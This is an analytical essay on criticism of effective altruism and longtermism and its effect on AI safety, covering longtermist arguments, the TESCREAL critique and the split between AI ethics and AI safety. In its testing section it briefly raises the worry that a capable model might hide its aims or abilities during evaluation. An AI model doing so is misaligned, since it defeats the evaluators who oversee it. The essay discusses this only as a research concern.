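# The backlash against effective altruism and longtermism, and what it has done to AI safety

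## The ideas under attack and who holds them

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them are also longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism as roughly the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. "Far" here can mean thousands or even millions of years away.

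Effective altruism and longtermism have drawn attacks since about 2021 from AI ethicists, academic philosophers, technology investors, the Trump administration and some AI safety researchers. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm, above all through loss of human control. Effective altruists have funded and staffed a good part of it, so hostility to them may also harm that work. How much has it done so? And did the values themselves provoke the hostility, or did something else, such as fraud, concentrated funding or a threat to business interests?

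### The movement, its money and AI safety

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. In *The sad decline of effective altruism*, a former organiser of a university group recalls the movement's early premises that people who live comfortably owe help to the very poor, and that the best charities achieve so much more than the worst that choosing well matters as much as giving at all. Concern for farm animals came early, largely through the philosopher Peter Singer, and concern about AI came later.

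The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Applying the second half of that definition requires a view of what humanity could otherwise have become, and people who agree about extinction can still disagree about that. For example, a world under a permanent dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people were alive in it.

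None of these commitments implies the others. A donor who buys bednets and never thinks about the far future is an effective altruist but not a longtermist. An engineer who works to keep AI systems under control because she wants her children to live is doing AI safety, even if she accepts neither philosophy. Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members of the movement, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

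The overlap in money is still large. The largest funder linked to the movement is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) attributes the change mainly to the organization's growing work with donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all causes, including a little over $200 million from those other donors, so Good Ventures still supplied roughly four-fifths.

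Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health has received much more money for many years. His claim about money now looks dated. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that programme put its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million and expected over $1 billion for 2026. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that funds health programmes in poor countries, reported $418 million in grants for 2025 in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) and thought it might reach or pass $1 billion in 2026. On these figures alone, the two causes now receive about the same amount, but the comparison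 is incomplete because Coefficient Giving also funds global health.

The people overlap as well, most visibly at the AI company Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is chief executive. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, though Time magazine found deep ties between the movement and the company's early staff and funders. Scribner also cites a report that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Several groups of critics hold it against effective altruists that they helped pay for one of the companies whose products they now warn about.

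### Astronomical Waste

The central longtermist argument predates the word "longtermism". In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars, which now goes unused, to support minds living good lives. Every year of delay in reaching that stage therefore means losing lives that might have existed.

Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost to delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star, then dividing by the operations per brain, gives room for 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. On these figures, a century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that simulated people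 are possible, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans per star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom acknowledges that the essay's argument up to this point favors hurrying. He then considers the chance that humanity never gets there. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause would last years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. The calculation can be reconstructed by assuming that the good period lasts one billion years. Starting it 10 million years late would lose 1% of it, and raising the probability that it happens by one percentage point would gain 1%. A longer period would justify an even longer delay.

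Bostrom addressed this argument to utilitarians, who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce. He thought the same conclusion followed for someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty, provided that she does not give a person's enjoyment of these goods less weight because many others already enjoy them or because it lies far in the future.

Bostrom's essay supports putting safety ahead of speed only if people who might never exist also have a claim on us. On the "person-affecting" view, only people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, have such a claim. Extinction would then matter because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. Bostrom ranks that loss with world poverty, hunger and disease, as a very important concern that does not outweigh all others. He adds that if people now living have even a small chance of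 surviving long enough to share in humanity's future in space, speed becomes much more important, because they may die of old age if progress is delayed for safety. An accelerationist, who wants AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation, could cite that passage in support.

### The case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. Strong longtermism holds that the top priority is improving the far future, which starts at some surprisingly distant point, say 100 years from now. More exactly, they claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take these decisions to be how a society or a person spends money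 that could go to any cause, and what career a person chooses.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, compares how much good the same amount of money can do in the near and far future. For the near future, they use the distribution of bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴, but they also do the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The smallest figure corresponds to humanity living only on Earth for a million years, at ten billion lives a century, with no conscious computers.

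| What $100 buys, in expected lives | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risk from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effect only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The billion would therefore reduce the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 by one in a trillion. They then multiply that reduction by the number of future people.

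In the right-hand column, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, spending on asteroids and pandemics does less good than spending the same money on bednets. Only AI safety does better, by a factor of 4,000, but the paper concedes that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the AI estimate. The version of the argument that relies least on cosmic futures therefore depends most heavily on a guess about what AI safety money can buy.

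These calculations concern what would be best, so Greaves and MacAskill add a principle about what people ought to do. They argue that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is small and no serious moral rule forbids it. They claim that choosing a charity or a career today meets those conditions. They deny that their view would justify atrocities for the sake of the long-term good. In a note, they write that serious prohibitions may be absolute or nearly so, and that some harmless route to the same good almost always exists.

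Greaves and MacAskill name three weak points in their own argument: the cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance of the very long-run effects of our actions, and what philosophers call fanaticism. For example, an expected-value calculation favours a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives over saving a thousand people for certain, even though anyone who takes the gamble will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill lean towards thinking that our intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, but they say the question is open. I think a reader could reasonably reject their argument on this point.

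Other critics find longtermism empty. *The sad decline of effective altruism* argues that asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness long predate the word "longtermism", and that longtermism has produced nothing both new and practical.

### The flourishing agenda

Both arguments so far put survival first. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill asks what follows if humanity survives but makes poor use of its future. He proposes a flourishing agenda that aims to go beyond preventing catastrophe and make the future very good.

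Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, contains the model. Set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. Let S be the probability of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future worth almost nothing, and let F be the expected value of the future given survival. The futures without survival contribute about zero, so only one term remains:

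expected value of the future ≈ S × F

MacAskill's illustrative numbers, which he describes as close to his own views, are an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best possible, giving an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would add 0.01. Raising the value of the future to 20% would add 0.08, eight times as much, because each factor's gain is multiplied by the size of the other. Making survival certain would add 0.02, while making the future perfect given survival would add 0.72, or 36 times as much.

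This argument depends on F being low. With S at 65% and F at 50%, a point of flourishing is worth only 1.3 times a point of survival, and if F were higher than S, a point of survival would be worth more. MacAskill argues that F is low because a near-best future is a narrow target that future people are unlikely to hit by default. A future could be wonderful by present standards and still score close to zero on his scale. People who don't share his view of how good the future could be have little reason to accept the 10% figure.

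The formula also leaves out difficulty. Gaining a point of flourishing may be much harder than gaining a point of survival, and MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in priority. Work on flourishing includes preventing small groups from seizing power with AI, giving AI systems good and reflective values, and settling who governs space and what rights digital beings have. His nearer goal is "viatopia", a state of society from which people can steer towards very good outcomes, and he does not claim to have a blueprint for utopia.

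MacAskill and Trammell also recognize that survival and flourishing appeal to different people. Most people do not want to die. The two estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all, based on the US government's value of about $10 million per statistical life. Nobody has a comparable wish to see distant galaxies put to their best use. They add that some people may resist efforts to promote flourishing, for instance by denying AI systems welfare rights out of self-interest. So if values alone provoke hostility, the flourishing agenda should provoke more of it than plain AI safety does.

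### The critics

AI ethicists, who study the harms that present systems cause, object that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Two critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, coined the acronym TESCREAL to group effective altruism and longtermism with older movements such as transhumanism. Academic philosophers dispute parts of the argument for longtermism, including its treatment of tiny probabilities and its apparent indifference to people alive now. Technology investors see effective altruism as a lobby for regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex"; "doomer" is a hostile name for people who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Trump administration officials took up the attack in September 2026, when the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

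Some AI safety researchers object from the other side. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. He is accusing them of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Williams, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. On the political left, Jacob Davis complains in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

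These people would struggle to agree on a policy, because Sacks thinks the movement wants too much control over AI companies, while Williams thinks it is too close to those companies to stop them.

### Five possible causes of the hostility

1. The value content, meaning what the views say is good, as distinct from the conduct, wealth or policies of the people who hold them. Hendrycks's objection is of this kind. It would stand if every effective altruist were poor, honest and without influence.
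2. Misconduct. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's best-known donor, of fraud. Hostility with this source should jump after a scandal and attach to people near it.
3. Concentrated money and power. A few donors and a small circle of acquaintances have great influence over a technology that affects everyone. A critic can object to that whatever the circle believes.
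4. Threatened interests. Forlini reports that the administration wants to keep AI regulation off the table, partly for fear of losing ground to China and partly for fear of a fall in the stock market. If interests drive the attacks, they should come from people whom regulation would cost something, and should start when regulation looks likely.
5. Manner or strangeness. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety researchers to people paid vast sums to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. Robinson half concedes the point when he calls the movement's ideas "just strange enough" that people misinterpret them.

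Critics rarely keep these objections separate. In the opening paragraphs of *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) discusses the billions that Anthropic's share sale could bring the movement, calls effective altruism a dangerous cult, and then turns to Bankman-Fried. A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". The wording alone doesn't show whether this was a real disagreement about the worth of animals, a feeling that people who count shrimp are odd, or a convenient way to discredit supporters of regulation.

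### Timeline

- 2003: Bostrom publishes *Astronomical Waste*.
- 2009: Ord and MacAskill found Giving What We Can.
- 2017: The word "longtermism" appears, and Open Philanthropy reportedly gives OpenAI $30 million.
- June 2021: Greaves and MacAskill issue *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as a working paper.
- November 2022: FTX collapses.
- 2024: Gebru and Torres publish their paper on TESCREAL.
- August 2025: MacAskill publishes the "Better Futures" essays.
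- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- September 2026: Trump administration officials attack effective altruism by name.
- November 2026: Davis and Williams criticise the movement's use of money and its ties to AI companies.

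## The TESCREAL critique and the replies to it

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. A year later she founded DAIR, a research institute independent of the big technology companies. Émile Torres is a philosopher and historian who belonged to the longtermist movement for years before turning against it. In April 2024 Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence" in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's introduction, where Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf complain that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

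Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can, though the people building it define it in incompatible ways. Gebru and Torres ask why companies spend billions on something so vague. Their answer has seven steps:

1. Several of the best-funded AI companies aim to build AGI, and engineering needs alone don't explain the aim.
2. Seven overlapping ideologies do explain it.
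3. These ideologies descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and many of their adherents still hold eugenicists' attitudes.
4. The same people founded and funded both the movements and the companies.
5. These people promise utopia if AGI goes well, warn of extinction if it goes badly, and treat both as reasons to build it themselves.
6. The race to build it already harms workers, the environment and marginalised groups.
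7. Researchers should give up on AGI and build systems with a defined purpose.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists three kinds of evidence for the critique: the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. None of these can show how many AI researchers hold the views being criticised. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI may not realise how close they are to these ideologies. Their claim is about the people who set the goals of the work and fund it.

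Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to the paper, sets out the seven ideologies roughly like this:

| Ideology | Core idea | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to remake their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should expand without limit, with free markets steering | The Extropy Institute, 1988 |
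| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a rupture in human history | Mark Plus coins "singularitarian", 1991 |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI above all | The blog LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
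| Longtermism | Shaping the far future well matters more than nearly anything happening today (close to strong longtermism) | Oxford, late 2010s |

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 discussion, Torres explains that the acronym began as shorthand, because listing the affiliations of every person in the paper was unmanageable. Nick Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, knew Goertzel well, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

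### The eugenics charge

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Its supporters wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a model. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. The second wave, which they date to the 1990s, grew out of genetic engineering and other technologies that might improve people within one generation, by individual choice.

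The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves. He named transhumanism in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Goertzel connects transhumanism to AGI. He co-edited the first book on the subject in 2007 and wanted "transhuman AGI". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected some eugenic influence on AI and was surprised to find the link so direct.

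The history is accurate about Huxley. But "eugenics" covers both forced sterilisation and letting adults choose to enhance themselves, and the word gets most of its moral force from the first. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics" and thinks that in practice it would also restrict freedom. Huxley's job at the Eugenics Society can't establish that prediction. To condemn living transhumanists, Gebru and Torres need evidence about what those people believe.

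In 1996 members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and some worried that journalists would call the movement neo-Nazi. Nick Bostrom posted to that list. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said he believed it, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023, and effective altruists argued on their forum about whether the apology was good enough. One commenter in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* called the email horrible and the apology reasonable, and another distrusted any defence that amounted to saying everyone makes mistakes. According to *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive*, some critics faulted Bostrom for not apologising for holding the view that had caused most of the offence.

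Bostrom's published work is better evidence about the doctrine than an old email, which is evidence only about him. Vice notes that he has listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones, among the existential threats to humanity. First-wave eugenicists had the same worry. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, however, gives selective breeding a single paragraph, where he says that a large programme would face major political and moral hurdles and that biotechnology would overtake it anyway.

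Gebru and Torres also point to leading longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, a writer on race and IQ, and to a scoring system that, according to the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, took points off candidates of average IQ. Together these examples show that some founders held racist views and that a preoccupation with IQ outlasted the 1990s, but they don't show how common such views are. Torres described the first essay in the series that preceded the paper as a catalogue of the more shocking instances, and anyone who searches thirty years of archives for such instances will find them. The paper doesn't compare them with other mailing lists or academic fields of the period, which would tell us more.

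The claimed link to eugenics is weakest for effective altruism. Singer's argument for giving to the poor does not draw on Huxley, and a person can accept it without wanting anyone to become posthuman. Gebru more or less granted this in the same discussion. She said that the "REAL" part of the acronym does not have to be transhumanist, and suggested that the common thread was maximising some kind of utility. Torres replied that a person can be an effective altruist, or even a longtermist, without being a utilitarian. If both are right, effective altruists do not have to accept utilitarianism or transhumanism, which provides the link to eugenics. They are connected to the rest of the bundle mostly by acquaintance, funding and overlapping membership.

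### Do shared origins show shared beliefs?

Ozy Brennan concedes more to the critics than most of their opponents do. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley argue from shared assumptions they often fail to notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, thinks anyone who builds AGI with present knowledge will kill everyone, and wants to stop AI research indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are to blame for deaths. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get strange quickly, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars.

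Brennan compares the TESCREAL label to the term "liberal democracy" in American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting, free speech and equality before the law. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what they share, but nobody could work out a senator's tax policy from it. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding the other six, when many effective altruists who worry about AI reject transhumanism.

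The comparison works well against Torres's looser essays but less well against the paper, where Gebru and Torres say that not everyone associated with AGI holds these views. It also gives the critics a defense, since a peasant who hated liberal democracy would have good reason to oppose both parties. Torres dislikes the space-faring posthuman future itself, and so has the same kind of reason to oppose both Yudkowsky and Andreessen.

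Other replies attack the critics' method of arguing from groupings and origins. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that a writer can discredit anything by placing it in an arbitrary set with some bad things, as bigots do when they blame moderate Muslims for terrorists. But the TESCREAL set isn't arbitrary, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in most of the movements in it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own talk of millenarian cults to theological quarrels of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that history is correct, few readers would think it settles whether longtermists are millenarian. Likewise, tracing AGI to Galton doesn't settle whether the critics are right about AGI.

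James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, a 2023 essay responding to the talks and articles that preceded the paper, he and Eli Sennesh accuse Gebru and Torres of using a conspiracy framework to connect advocates of these ideas with eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. They made the same case in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what a different futurism could look like.

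Calling the critique a conspiracy theory is unfair, because Gebru and Torres describe public affiliations and published grants and allege no secret plan. Hughes's political argument is better, since wanting longer lives or altered bodies doesn't commit a person to racial hierarchy or free markets. J. B. S. Haldane, the British biologist who in the 1920s imagined growing babies outside the womb, later became a Communist. If left-wing and right-wing transhumanists both exist, the politics that Gebru and Torres dislike must come from something besides transhumanism, and an obvious possible source is the wealth of its present sponsors.

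### Who paid for the race

The paper's financial evidence is more persuasive than its genealogy of the ideologies. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to work on superintelligent AI. Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn backed DeepMind, whose founders secured Thiel's money after a conference on the singularity. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

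Some of the links in Globaia's diagram are weak. It lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under xAI, Musk's AI company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI. The diagram therefore shows Hendrycks as a channel for the movement's money, although he is one of its sharper critics.

Gebru and Torres conclude that TESCREAL ideologies "drive the AGI race". This is plausible for the early years. Gebru recalls that a decade earlier most AI researchers laughed at Musk's talk of summoning the devil, so it mattered that a few rich believers were willing to fund AGI. The claim is harder to defend for the period after 2022. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. By then, investors had a commercial reason to fund AGI even if they held none of these beliefs.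 The ideologies may have started a race that ordinary commercial competition now keeps going.

### Does the label fit people who want to stop?

Torres sorts the movement into accelerationists and doomers, and says the two groups imagine the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. DAIR's page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes Torres calling the effective altruist and accelerationist visions of the future "more or less identical". In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the last part of Truthdig's 2023 series, Torres had already traced AI boosters and doomers to common origins. Andreessen seems to have enjoyed the label, because for a while he called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

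The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the AI safety side, first found this grouping absurd but later took it seriously. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he treats ethics, safety and accelerationism as three camps, any two of which could in principle ally against the third. He wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists. Torres groups safety with the accelerationists, arguing that people who now call for a slowdown will rejoin the race as soon as they believe they know how to control AI.

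Häggström finds some support for Torres's theory. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023 and kept racing. AI safety researchers treated talk of slowing down as nearly taboo until about 2022, for fear of looking like Luddites. But the theory proves little about Yudkowsky. Nearly everyone who opposes a technology because it is unsafe would drop the objection if it became safe. The important question for policy is what they want while it remains unsafe, and Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree completely on that.

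Yudkowsky's position is much closer to that of Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres has attacked Yudkowsky for favouring a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that build forbidden AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and doubts that anyone could enforce Torres's moratorium without the threat of force. That overstates the case, since trade sanctions and control of the chip supply fall well short of war. But Torres and Yudkowsky both want AGI stopped, so whatever their views on space colonisation, both have to explain how they would enforce a ban.

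The TESCREAL label fits worst for people who came to fear AI late. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI, and Gebru says Bengio "was not in that bundle". She attributes his change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and wonders whether scientists want to feel important. For Hinton, she mentions his former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. None of this addresses the reasons either man gives. If scientists with no history in these movements reach the same conclusion about extinction, then people can reach it without the ideology.

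### Utopia and the means to reach it

Torres gave three reasons for leaving longtermism: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding the arguments in population ethics weaker than expected, and studying utopian movements that turned violent. The third is the most serious accusation. According to Torres, those movements combined a vision of paradise with roughly utilitarian reasoning, which makes it hard to say which means of reaching paradise are forbidden.

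Brennan answers that the alarming passages are mostly thought experiments. For example, Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each suffer a speck of dust in the eye. Academic ethicists publish comparable puzzles all the time, and nobody could act on this one. Brennan also goes through Torres's complaints about what effective altruists actually do and finds fundraising, advising governments, courting influential people and coaching members on how to talk to journalists, all of which other movements do too.

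Brennan adds that people who work on AI risk usually expect dangerous AI soon and consider the danger substantial, so they don't need to multiply a tiny probability by trillions of future people. This is largely right about motives, but critics did not invent the multiplication. Gebru remembers that more than ten years before the 2023 discussion, an acquaintance who had been to an effective altruism conference explained that even a minute chance of extinction by AI outweighed everything else because of the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI spending has the same form.

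Brennan admits that everyone eventually "gets off the crazy train", the effective altruist phrase for refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion, and that hardly anyone can explain why they stop where they do. The safeguard against Torres's scenario is therefore the decency and common sense of the people involved, not the philosophy itself. That may be enough for a seminar or a charity, but it is less reassuring when some of the same people run AI companies. Torres has the stronger argument on this narrow point.

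Brennan in turn accuses Torres of utopianism. In 2021 Torres proposed slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and elsewhere called for an end to economic growth. Brennan points out that for most of history about half of all children died before they were 15, and that 96% now survive. Brennan concludes that the critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". This is a strong objection to the 2021 essay, but it doesn't apply to the First Monday paper, which recommends building useful technology of a more limited kind. Nor does it apply to Gebru, who called herself a technologist trying to get on with her work. Brennan says early on that the reply will deal mostly with Torres, so it leaves the engineering half of the paper unanswered.

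### Without the genealogy

Gebru and Torres's argument about testing holds even if a reader rejects the material on Galton, Huxley and the mailing list. An engineer who builds a tool to detect a crop disease can photograph diseased and healthy leaves, measure how often the tool is wrong, and tell farmers when to ignore it. A company that sells a system for doing anything has no such list of cases to check. Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers and solve maths problems, and took offline after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. General models have improved enormously since, so Galactica is poor evidence about what they can do. But even a model that performs well is hard to test, and the difficulty may grow as people trust these models with more.

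AI companies can reply that they test for particular dangers. Häggström mentions that OpenAI made persuasion one of the four main categories in its 2023 programme for monitoring dangerous abilities. Such tests help, but they cover only the dangers somebody thought of. AI safety researchers also worry that a capable model might hide its aims or abilities during testing. Häggström writes that nobody has yet presented a convincing plan for keeping such systems aligned with human values. He and Gebru could agree that the makers of general systems cannot show that those systems are safe.

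The evidence for the reported harms also doesn't depend on the genealogy. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. The owners of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child abuse material in it. Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although their models performed poorly in those languages. These harms are good reasons to regulate AI companies but weak evidence of ideology's influence, because firms with no interest in posthumans also underpay contractors and check their materials too little.

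Gebru and Torres charge that companies use the word "safety" to escape scrutiny. That charge doesn't depend on a link to eugenicists either, and the signatures of the three chief executives lend it some weight. The broader suspicion of AI safety researchers as a group fails without the supposed common descent, because nothing else connects a critic of the labs like Yudkowsky to what the labs do.

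### The rift between AI ethics and AI safety

The two fields were on bad terms before the acronym existed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in November 2022 that they "despise each other", and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Gebru already disliked effective altruism by then. She recalls that it "rubbed me the wrong way" when she first heard of it, because it seemed so abstract and remote from the people around her. At first she could avoid its members. She says she went public once their money had become so important in AI that researchers had to either go along with them or deal with them constantly, and she felt they were stopping her from doing her job.

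On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 33,000 people signed, including Musk. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. The four replied within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that the letter put the hypothetical dangers that concern longtermists ahead of harms that were already happening. Gebru later listed the problems they wanted governments to address: synthetic text polluting the information people rely on, exploited data workers, AI used against refugees at borders, and false accusations based on face recognition.

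A pause and those measures are compatible, and both would have constrained the same companies, so the two groups might have campaigned together. But Gebru saw the letter as part of a recurring cycle in which the same people warn of apocalypse and then start a company to prevent it. She cited Musk, who she said signed the letter and announced his own AI company "the next day". Globaia dates the founding of xAI to three months after he signed, which still reflects poorly on him.

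By the end of 2023, *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* had described two criticisms of alignment research, the branch of AI safety that tries to give AI systems the right goals. Some critics called it elitist, arguing that rich people worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first. Some ethicists used the TESCREAL critique to deny the research any moral or intellectual legitimacy. This second criticism does more damage to cooperation, because researchers can respond to a charge of neglecting discrimination by working on it, but they can't change where their field's ideas came from.

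Häggström expected the hostility to be mutual but concluded that it wasn't. He writes that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, while the safety researchers he spoke to hardly ever resented the ethicists' actual work. He is not neutral, but he also gives a specific example of unfair treatment. Hinton had called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but had added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting the addition. Even the full quotation ranks the threat of replacement above bias, which is what they object to, but the cut made Hinton seem to dismiss bias and discrimination altogether.

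He also questions whether attention to one field takes anything from the other. Attention to extinction might use up a fixed supply of public concern, or it might make people more concerned about AI in general. Grunewald (2023) found that attention and resources for AI ethics seemed to grow after the open letters, though other events that year may have contributed. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people became more supportive of work on ethics problems after reading about AI safety. Neither result is conclusive, but both are evidence against the distraction theory.

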